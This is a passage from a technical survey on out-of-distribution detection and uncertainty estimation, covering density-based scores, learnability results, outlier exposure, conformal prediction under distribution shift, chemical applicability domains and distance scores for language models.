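Suppose the user models the ID data as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and treats low density as suspect. The correct model, with $\mu = 0$, has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving $\mu$ to the left worsens the fit but improves detection, because points on the left no longer look suspect. The AUROC approaches its maximum, 0.921, as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, where the model doesn't fit the ID data at all.

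This trick depends on knowing which side the OOD inputs will come from. The last column of the table shows the AUROC when the OOD inputs have a mean of −2 instead.

| Mean of the model | OOD inputs around 2 | OOD inputs around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Minus infinity | 0.921 | 0.079 |

If both sides are equally likely, the correct model is the best of the three. The example proves that a better density can give a worse detector for a particular OOD distribution, but not that a user who knows nothing about the OOD distribution should choose a worse model.

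Density also depends on how the user records the data. If a measurement is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its density is the same at 0.1 and 0.5. If the laboratory records the square of the measurement, those results become 0.01 and 0.25, and the density is five times as high at 0.01 as at 0.25. The ratio of densities in Bayes' rule doesn't change, because squaring alters both densities at a given result by the same factor.

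A model can also be accurate about details that don't matter for detection. Li and colleagues imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If dogs and cats are equally common and a model captures the frequency of each breed, it gives a dog about a hundredth of the likelihood of a cat, which doesn't help detect other animals.

Some researchers instead use typicality, which measures whether an input lies in a region that contains most of the probability. In 1,024 dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a standard Gaussian have a length of about 32. The origin has the highest density, but its length is 0, so it is atypical by length. However, the average of its coordinates is also 0, which is typical for points from this distribution. Whether an input counts as typical therefore depends on which property the user checks, just as its distance from other inputs depends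 on the chosen representation.

Real models show similar problems. Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models can give OOD inputs higher likelihoods than ID ones, and Zhang and colleagues studied such failures in 2021. Li and colleagues, who cite both papers, gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fit ImageNet features less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, detected iNaturalist species fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

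### What ID data alone can teach a detector

These failures raise the question of whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, studies this mathematically. It defines detection as learnable for a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm, trained only on ID data, converges to the best possible error rate as the data grow, whichever pair is the true one.

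No algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs for every possible pair of in-distribution (ID) and OOD distributions. Where ID and OOD inputs overlap, the best decision depends on how common each kind is, and ID data contain no information about the OOD kind. Fang and colleagues prove that learning can remain impossible even when the two never overlap. For detectors made from fully connected neural networks, they show that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it gives little assurance in practice.

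Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They distinguish between uniform learning, where a fixed number of training inputs is enough for every pair of distributions, and non-uniform learning, where the number can depend on the pair. They first strengthen the negative result, disproving one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. They show that if the only assumption is that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, even non-uniform learning is impossible, because OOD inputs could lie in any gap between the training inputs, however small.

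Learning becomes possible if ID and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. An input within $\tau$ of a training input then can't be OOD, so the algorithm accepts all such inputs and rejects the rest. This is a nearest-neighbour rule with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. It rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set fills the ID region. If that region also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of training inputs is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for non-overlapping distributions when either the ID or the OOD densities are smooth enough.

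The required number of training examples can still be enormous. A unit cube in ten dimensions contains ten billion smaller cubes with sides of 0.1, and the training set would need examples in nearly all the regions where ID inputs are common. The theorem also requires the gap to exist in the representation that the detector uses. Cats and dogs may be well separated as images, but a guarantee based on that gap is useless if the network gives them the same features.

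Both papers require success on every OOD distribution in a collection, including the least favourable one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do better because real data and benchmarks are easier. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style, but they still conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

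### What outlier exposure and pretraining repair

Outlier exposure gives the network some of the missing information. It works like the training with noise images described earlier, but uses real pictures as the OOD examples. The usual loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers.

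Wang and Aitchison combined this idea with a Bayesian network. Their loss uses the probability that annotators disagree, so they can treat outliers as data in Bayes' rule. They trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with small ImageNet images as outliers. The table shows the AUROC on OOD datasets that they did not use as outliers.

| ID images | OOD images | Bayesian, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Both combined |
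|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.897 |

The combination was clearly best and detected artificial noise and blobs almost perfectly. However, textures, house numbers and noise are all very different from the in-distribution images, so these results don't show whether it would detect a new kind of animal.

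Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images, helped a CIFAR-10 network detect images from most datasets of new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. Outlier exposure also lowered the network's accuracy on familiar images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, such as damaged photographs of the same ten classes.

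The network can instead learn an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained such a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers for the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Outliers therefore help most when they resemble the OOD inputs that will appear in use.

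Better scores also seem to benefit from training with outliers. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces LogitGap, a score based on the gap between the highest logit and the others. LogitGap lowered FPR@95 by 2.26% compared with the highest class probability. In networks trained with MixOE, a form of outlier exposure, the reduction was 8.29%.

Large-scale pretraining instead gives the network more varied features before it learns the ID classes. A network trained on many kinds of animals is more likely to have features that separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues found that, across 54 models, more accurate ImageNet classifiers generally detected OOD images better. Above about 75% accuracy, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended on the pretraining data.

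Some of the best models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. They had much higher AUROC than other models with similar accuracy, probably because they had already learned about the "unfamiliar" classes. Such pretraining is useful if it covers the inputs that will appear in use, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of new inputs. Even with DINOv2, the best of six detection scores remained well below the oracle.

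### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Missing an OOD input may not matter if the model's prediction is right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that systems that monitor a network in use should aim to reject its wrong predictions. They define the network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call the detection of all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection.

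One advantage of judging uncertainty measures by whether they flag wrong predictions is that nobody has to decide where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. The images don't clearly become OOD at any one step, but each prediction can still be scored as right or wrong.

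They then tested how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one by using the known source of every image to reject all OOD images and accept all ID ones. The tests covered two networks and 27 OOD data sets with new classes, covariate shifts or adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. On the data sets with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the networks also misclassified some ID images. It missed more errors under covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

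As in the earlier example with unfamiliar molecules, the result also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a network misclassifies 630 of 10,000 familiar images and also receives 100 images from new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of the 730 errors, or 14%.

The choice of aim also changed the ranking of six real detectors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but was not among the standouts at detecting OOD inputs. When Guérin and colleagues fitted the boxes without misclassified training images, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejected predictions that were wrong stayed at about 68%.

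This view also appears in later work on safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good detector as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever their source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

Changing the aim addresses only part of Li and colleagues' criticism. Every label that an airplane-cat-truck network gives to a dog is wrong, so each dog it accepts is an undetected error. The objection is much weaker under covariate shift. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data came from many genres, and the OOD data consisted only of image captions. Four logit-based scores accepted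 95% or more of the captions at the usual threshold, which is no better than guessing. But the same three answers still apply to captions, so if BART classified them correctly, accepting them was the right decision. Li and colleagues themselves would often prefer a model that handles such shifts well to one that flags them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third criterion, which rejects an input if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. This could catch a confident prediction based on irrelevant details, but probably not the dog, whose image produces the features that the network uses to recognise cats.

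Detectors that target errors still need representative test data. Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count on labelled data sets, but those counts only apply to the kinds of shift in those data sets. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes a related point about inputs outside a system's intended use. Developers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but they need a representative sample of such inputs to justify a figure for how many it will catch.

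They can justify a figure for a narrower check. The paper's example is a component intended for vehicles in Germany. If half of all cases outside its intended use occur because the vehicle has left the country, and a check detects 99% of those, it catches at least 49.5% of all such cases. That estimate depends on knowing how often vehicles leave Germany, but not on whether a neural network flags foreign roads as unusual.

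## From a score to a decision

A score only affects a decision once a user sets a threshold and chooses what happens to the inputs that cross it. Held-out familiar data are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms. To decide how many unfamiliar inputs it is acceptable to miss, the user also needs to know how harmful a miss is and roughly how common such inputs are. Another approach uses a model's past errors to produce intervals or probabilities that a user can act on directly, but these are only reliable if new inputs resemble the old ones.

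### Setting a threshold from held-out data

Suppose a chemist wants to accept at least 95% of familiar molecules. The chemist scores $n$ familiar molecules that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the score, sorts the scores from low to high, and uses the one at position

$$k = \lceil 0.95\,(n+1) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 molecules, this is the 95th smallest score. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove that a new molecule then passes with a probability of at least 95% if it is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Exchangeable means that every order of the 100 molecules is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and 95 of those ranks pass.

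Unlike the z-score rule for nearest-neighbour distances, this rule doesn't assume a normal distribution. It needs at least 19 held-out molecules, because with fewer the position $k$ is past the end of the list. The 95% is an average over possible held-out sets. A threshold from a single set of 99 molecules will typically accept between 93% and 97% of familiar molecules.

Many published thresholds are set by convention. *From QSAR to deep learning*, which predicts whether chemicals cause mutations, sets its similarity cut-off at the 75th percentile of the similarities among training compounds. *SIGMAP*, a tool for predicting how strongly compounds bind to a receptor, sets its cut-off by averaging the shorter distances between training compounds and adding a margin with a default setting of 0.5. Neither rule fixes in advance the share of familiar molecules it will reject.

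### Costs and base rates

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It raises 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. If a stricter threshold on the same score catches 60% of OOD inputs and flags 1% of the rest, it raises 60 correct flags and 99 false ones. Then 38% of flags are right, but the detector misses 40 OOD inputs instead of 20.

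| Threshold | OOD inputs caught | OOD inputs missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Stricter | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

The looser threshold catches 20 more OOD inputs but raises 396 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed case does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 10% of inputs were OOD, it would catch 200 more and raise 360 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice if a missed case did more than 1.8 times as much harm. The best threshold therefore changes when OOD inputs become more common, even if the detector stays the same.

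If the user can convert the score into a probability $p$ that the input is OOD, there is a direct rule. Accepting the input has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any input with more than a 2% chance of being OOD.

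The harm from a miss also depends on whether the prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of OOD inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and that within each group the detector is equally likely to flag right and wrong predictions. The looser threshold's 575 flags then include about 74 wrong predictions, or 13%, compared with an error rate of 10% across all predictions. A user who mainly wants to avoid errors gains very little from these flags.

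### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response to high uncertainty is to abstain, which means giving no prediction. Abstaining suits drug screening better than hospital imaging, because a chemist has plenty of other molecules to choose from, while somebody at the hospital still has to read the scan.

Deferring the 575 flagged cases to a person takes more than 57 hours at six minutes each. Deferral helps only if the person does better than the model, and wrong outlines of Covid-19 lesions can look plausible even to radiologists.

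The user can also apply a cruder rule, such as treating an unfamiliar molecule as toxic until someone tests it, or a milder one, such as keeping the prediction but giving it less weight. *Guidance on the establishment of the residue definition for dietary risk assessment* allows assessors to use a prediction from outside a model's applicability domain only as supporting information or as part of the weight of evidence. If the software gives no information about the domain, assessors can check how well the model predicts similar substances with known measurements.

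Collecting labels takes the longest, but it is the only one of these responses that can improve later predictions. It is most useful when many flagged inputs belong to the same new family. But labelling only flagged inputs can't show how many OOD inputs the detector misses. In the example with the looser threshold, 20 of the 9,425 accepted inputs are OOD, so labelling a random 500 of them would find about one.

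### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies the same ranking argument to a model's errors instead of its inputs. In the common "split" version, the user:

1. trains a model on one part of the data,
2. calculates its errors $|y_i - \hat y_i|$ on $n$ other examples, called the calibration set,
3. sorts the errors and takes the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, called $q$, and
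4. gives each new prediction the interval $\hat y \pm q$.

Suppose nine calibration errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5, and the user wants 80% coverage, so $\alpha = 0.2$. The position is 8, so $q$ is the eighth-smallest error, 0.9, and a prediction of 6.0 gets the interval from 5.1 to 6.9. If the new molecule is exchangeable with the nine others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks and is among the eight smallest with probability 80%. This holds even for a poor model, but its larger calibration errors make the intervals wider.

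These intervals all have the same width. The adaptive version divides each calibration error by $\hat\sigma(x)$, an estimate of the typical error size for inputs like $x$. It then finds $q$ among the scaled errors and uses the interval $\hat y \pm q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. If $q = 1.8$, a molecule with $\hat\sigma = 0.5$ gets an interval of ±0.9 and one with $\hat\sigma = 1$ gets ±1.8. The estimate can come from an implicit measure, such as disagreement between trees, or an explicit one, such as distance to the training data.

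For a classifier, the usual error score is one minus the probability of the true class. If $q = 0.7$, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3, so probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 give a set of two classes. The set is empty if no class reaches the cut-off. Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, interpret an empty set as a sign that a compound is unlike anything in the calibration set. But a familiar compound can also get an empty set if its class is ambiguous, and an OOD compound with a confident prediction gets a set of one class.

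The coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all new inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage if they always contain the correct label for the people it has memorised and never do for the others. Coverage generally can't be guaranteed for every possible input without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets, but it can be for a few groups specified in advance.

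### Venn-ABERS

Venn-ABERS turns a classifier's raw score into a calibrated probability. It relies on isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. The user fits this function to the calibration set twice, once with the new molecule added as non-toxic and once with it added as toxic. This gives a lower and an upper probability of toxicity, $p_0$ and $p_1$, which the user can merge into

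$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

Suppose the new molecule falls on a step with ten calibration molecules, eight of them toxic, and adding it doesn't change the steps. Then $p_0 = 8/11 = 0.73$, $p_1 = 9/11 = 0.82$ and $p = 0.75$. With 80 toxic molecules out of 100, $p_0$ and $p_1$ would be 0.79 and 0.80. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it narrows as the calibration set grows. However, the gap depends only on where the raw score falls, so an unfamiliar molecule with a common score gets a narrow gap.

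*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) points out that such probabilities are easier to combine with the losses from different errors than conformal prediction's output is. If missing a toxic molecule is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting a harmless one, the chemist should reject any molecule whose probability of being toxic exceeds 0.1.

### Why both lose their guarantee

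Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, and *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) proves calibration for observations drawn independently from the same distribution. Molecules from a new family usually meet neither condition. If their errors are larger than those in the calibration set, a new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. For normally distributed errors, doubling their size reduces the coverage of a 90% interval to 59%. If 80% of calibration molecules with a certain score were toxic but only half of the new ones are, Venn-Abers will still return a probability of about 0.8.

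Tibshirani and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Intervals with a target of 90% covered 90.2% of ordinary test points, but 82.2% of points in a test set resampled to make some conditions more common. Larger shifts can reduce coverage further. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction on images fell from 87% with the mildest noise to 50% with the strongest.

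### Adapting to a shift

Tibshirani and colleagues restore coverage by giving more weight to calibration errors from inputs that will be more common in use. The weight of an input is

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among new inputs}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among calibration inputs}},$$

and $q$ becomes a quantile of the weighted errors.

Suppose 90% of calibration molecules belong to family A, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% belong to family B, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 2. The unweighted 90% interval is about ±0.95. If the new molecules are 10% A and 90% B, that interval covers only 52% of them. Weighting the calibration molecules from A by 1/9 and those from B by 9 widens the interval to ±1.78, which covers 90% of the new molecules.

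The correction assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, that the user knows the weights, and that every kind of new input also occurs in the calibration data. If the calibration set contains no molecules from family B, the user cannot estimate the size of the model's errors on that family by reweighting.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common formula for its effective size is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. For 90 molecules from A and 10 from B, the effective size is about 12 instead of 100. On the wing data, weighting with the true ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between repetitions.

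The user has to estimate the weights from unlabelled new inputs, for example by training a classifier to distinguish them from calibration inputs. Hosni and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Laghuvarapu and colleagues that does this for molecules. The method may restore only part of the lost coverage, because a chemist often has too few structures from the new region to estimate the shift well. Each new set of molecules also requires a new calibration.

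Other adaptations make different assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weights for label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) deals with new inputs that depend on the training data, as when a chemist synthesises the molecules that a model rates highest. Standard weighting doesn't apply there because it assumes that the new distribution was fixed in advance.

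If the user knows only that the shift is small, a bound may be enough. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage is at least $1 - \alpha - \rho$ if this distance is at most $\rho$. With a target of 90% and $\rho = 0.05$, coverage can't fall below 85%. In the example with two families, $\rho$ is 0.8, so the bound guarantees only 10% coverage, although the actual coverage is 52%.

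Robust methods widen the sets in advance to allow for any shift up to a chosen size. The most robust version in *A Unified Perspective* kept its guarantee for all three kinds of image damage, but only at the two mildest of five levels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on unlabelled new data, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. The method assumes a limit on how much the inputs within each class have changed, and gives larger sets to reduce the loss of coverage.

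Collecting new labels avoids most of these assumptions. Zhou and colleagues use part of a small labelled sample from the new population to train an "audit" model that predicts whether the old classifier is right, and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. The audit model can take distances, class probabilities and disagreement within an ensemble as inputs, so it can combine explicit and implicit measures. The guarantee then applies to the new population until that population changes.

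None of this helps with a semantic shift if the true class isn't among the possible answers. For a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, even a set with all three labels is wrong when the image shows a dog.

### Testing whether a domain check identifies unreliable uncertainty

The adaptations all need some information about the new population. Hosni and colleagues ask whether a simple distance rule can instead show which uncertainty estimates to distrust before anyone has measured the new molecules. In the COX-2 example, the coverage of their 68% intervals fell from 69% on a random fold to 61% on unfamiliar clusters. Some molecules in those clusters may still have been close enough to the training data to have reliable intervals.

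They predicted properties with random forests on Morgan fingerprints. For numerical properties, they repeated adaptive conformal prediction over 20 random splits of the data, three quarters for training and one quarter for calibration, and took the median of the interval limits. For categorical properties, they used a version of Venn-ABERS that combines five splits. Their domain rule is the three-nearest-neighbour check described earlier, which uses no measured properties.

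The tests covered five groups of data:

- 12 sets on toxicity from the Tox21 programme, with test compounds released later
- 12 sets from the ChEMBL database that record whether compounds are active against a biological target, with test compounds published later
- 21 ChEMBL sets that record how strong the activity is, with whole clusters of similar compounds held out
- about 5,000 compounds from the agrochemical company Syngenta, classed by whether their half-life in soil exceeds 100 days
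- about 22,000 Syngenta compounds with measurements of logP, which describes how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water

For both Syngenta collections, they trained on everything measured before a certain date and tested on the next batch, at four different dates.

To compare molecules inside and outside the domain, they calculated "shift metrics", each of which is the value of a performance measure inside the domain minus its value outside. If intervals cover 67% of values inside and 58% outside, the shift metric for coverage is 9 percentage points. For measures such as average error, where lower is better, a negative value means the domain rule works. They tested significance by randomly reassigning the inside and outside labels up to 1,000 times.

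The table shows how often performance was better inside the domain. Each range gives the lowest and highest share across the measures and test sets. The last column counts only differences that remained significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

| Data | Molecules outside the domain | Predictions better inside | Uncertainty better inside | Uncertainty significantly better inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
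| Tox21 toxicity | 2–4% | 25–100% | 67–100% | 0% |
| ChEMBL, active or not | 57–96% | 67–83% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| ChEMBL, strength of activity | 0–90% | 85–100% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta, soil | 15–39% (both Syngenta sets) | 0–75% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Syngenta, logP | 15–39% (both Syngenta sets) | 100% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

In most comparisons, uncertainty estimates were more reliable inside the domain. For the 21 ChEMBL sets on strength of activity, average coverage was lower outside the domain about 75% of the time. Average coverage inside the domain came very close to the 68% target on several sets but never reached it. For logP, coverage inside the domain exceeded 68% at two of the four dates and almost reached it at a third, while coverage outside never reached 68%.

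The statistical evidence is weaker than the direction of the results suggests. On the ChEMBL strength data, interval width was the only uncertainty measure with any significant differences after adjustment, and width alone doesn't show that intervals are less reliable. For logP, the difference in width was significant at all four dates, and the difference in coverage was significant at one.

Some results lacked statistical significance because only 4 to 20 molecules in each Tox21 test set fell outside the domain. The training compounds were so varied that few new ones looked remote from them. In the first ChEMBL group, by contrast, the rule placed up to 96% of the new molecules outside the domain, so a chemist who rejected all of those would have few predictions left.

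In 6.8% of the significant differences, performance was better outside the domain. This is slightly above the 5.5% of false findings that the adjustment should allow. Hosni and colleagues attribute these cases to chance, which is plausible but not certain. In two groups of data, being outside the domain affected predictions more often than it affected uncertainty estimates.

The choice of measure also matters. For one ChEMBL target, the stated probabilities were compared with the share of active compounds among test molecules with similar probabilities. Between the random and the later test set, the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.17, but the typical difference between the stated probability and the active share stayed at 0.12. A tester could conclude that calibration had collapsed or that it had barely changed, depending on which measure they used.

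### Is a separate domain check redundant?

Some chemists use the model's own uncertainty to define the applicability domain, which would make a separate check unnecessary. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, for example, calls a compound "out-of-domain" if its predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. This rule excludes ambiguous compounds, but it would accept the molecule with the strange ring, whose predicted probability of being non-toxic was 0.93.

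Jeliazkova and colleagues make a stronger case for relying on uncertainty estimates. They applied adaptive conformal prediction to more than 100 models in VEGA, a free program for predicting chemical properties, without retraining the models. For numerical properties, an additional model estimated the size of each error from the molecule's fingerprint. VEGA also has a domain index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines similarity to the training data with other checks. The conformal method didn't use this index, but its intervals tended to be narrower where the index was high, with a median rank correlation of −0.33 over 52 properties.

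With a target of 90%, the intervals covered 88.8% of values at low index values and 99.2% at high ones. This suggests the method can remain reliable far from the training data, but the figures include training as well as test compounds, and models usually make smaller errors on training compounds. Jeliazkova and colleagues also applied the method to about 500,000 chemicals from a US government inventory. Half of the numerical predictions had an index below 0.5, and their intervals spanned 47% of the training range on average, compared with 26% at high index values. They treated these chemicals as having no measured values, so they couldn't check coverage on the compounds for which it was most in doubt.

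Two examples show that a domain check alone can discard a useful prediction or accept a nearly useless one. The index for 2,3,4-trichloroaniline was 0, so a strict rule would have discarded its prediction. The model put the compound's toxicity to fish in the highest class instead of the second highest, but the prediction set contained both classes, and both count as acutely toxic. The index for the herbicide trifluralin was 1, so the check would have accepted its prediction, but the interval for the dose that causes no liver damage covered about 60% of the training range.

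Jeliazkova and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, and suggest using domain indices as the $\hat\sigma(x)$ in adaptive intervals. A separate check is still needed, because the calibration set determines how quickly intervals should widen with distance, and errors may not keep growing at the same rate beyond it. Jeliazkova and colleagues use decision trees to estimate errors for numerical properties. If a new ring sets only fingerprint bits that were off in every training molecule, no tree can have split on those bits, so the ring doesn't affect the error estimate, although the Tanimoto distance does count those bits.

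A separate check is also valuable when the user selects inputs for their confident predictions. *PROFIS*, a method for designing new molecules, searches for those that a classifier most confidently labels as active. The search selects for high confidence, so confidence can't serve as an independent check on the results. *PROFIS* therefore defines its domain by distance.

The evidence therefore favours using both a domain check and an uncertainty estimate, but it doesn't show how much the check adds when the estimate is already good. Hosni and colleagues leave it to future work to compare their distance rule directly with a threshold on uncertainty, such as the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$. Until then, they suggest using predictions and uncertainty estimates only inside the domain, and treating any prediction outside it as maximally uncertain.

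### Applicability, reliability and decidability

Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016, *Applicability domain*) propose an order for these checks. They argue that the term "applicability domain" mixes up confidence in the model, in the individual prediction and in the final decision. Hanser (2018, *Applicability Domain*) presents the resulting procedure as a series of questions.

| Stage | Question | Examples of checks | Who sets the limit | Result if it fails |
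|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Can I use this model? | Supported type of compound, descriptor ranges, no unseen structural features | Model designer | Outside the applicability domain |
| Reliability | Is the prediction reliable enough? | Close neighbours, good measurements for them, accurate predictions for them | User | Outside the reliability domain |
| Decidability | Can I make a clear decision? | Agreement between trees, a high enough class probability | User | Undecided |

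The molecule with the strange ring fails the applicability check because no training compound contains that ring, so its probability of 0.93 is not used in the decision. A molecule made of familiar parts but with no close neighbours passes the applicability check but fails the reliability check. One with many well-measured neighbours, half of them toxic, passes both checks but is labelled "undecided" at the decidability check.

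These results call for different responses. A molecule outside the applicability domain needs another model or a laboratory test, while one outside the reliability domain may need only measurements on a few similar compounds. If the uncertainty about an undecided molecule is aleatoric, more data of the same kind may not help, but a new descriptor might.

The procedure fits Hosni and colleagues' findings because it checks that the molecule is familiar before using the uncertainty estimate. They assign common domain methods to the applicability and reliability stages, and uncertainty estimation to decidability. However, their study tests only one distance rule, not the whole sequence. A strict sequence would also discard the useful prediction set for trichloroaniline, so attaching a warning may be better than stopping when a partial answer has value.

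Each stage also adds false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly stops 5% of familiar molecules, the whole procedure stops between 5% and 15% of them, depending on how often the checks stop the same molecules, and about 14% if their errors are independent. A user who wants to wrongly stop only 5% overall must set looser limits at each stage, or choose the limits together by running held-out molecules through the whole procedure.

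## Measuring unfamiliarity in language models

A chemist can check whether a molecule is familiar because the training compounds are recorded. Users of a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually have no such record. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the training data are either unknown or too vast to search, so nobody can practically confirm whether they include a particular fact.

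Implicit measures are also harder to compute for language models. Few users can afford to train several language models for an ensemble, and many commercial models return only text, without probabilities or internal representations. Disagreement is also hard to measure in free text, because answers such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" can mean the same thing but differ in most of their words.

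Even if a language model's training data were published, it would still be unclear which inputs are OOD. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) note in *AP-OOD* that these models are trained in several phases, which makes the in-distribution ambiguous. A limerick in medieval Latin might resemble some of the pretraining text but nothing in the later instruction-tuning data. The training data are also so broad that it is hard to find test inputs clearly outside them.

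### Distance to a reference set

Distance scores are still possible if the user can read the model's hidden states, which are the internal representations it computes for each token at each layer. The user chooses a reference set of texts, fits a Gaussian to their hidden states and scores a new text by the Mahalanobis distance of its hidden states from that Gaussian.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured unfamiliarity this way for PEGASUS, a model they fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. They represented each article as a single vector, the average of the last-layer hidden states over all its tokens, and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors of 10,000 training articles. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, they fitted the background Gaussian to a broad collection of web pages. A positive relative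 distance means that the article is closer to general web text than to BBC news. They also computed both the ordinary and the relative distance from the hidden states of the summaries.

Averaging over tokens can hide unusual features of a text. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average (0, 0), so their distances are the same. Fitting the Gaussian to individual tokens instead separates them. If each feature has a noise variance of 0.01, a token at (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1, and one at (1, −1) has a squared distance of about 200.

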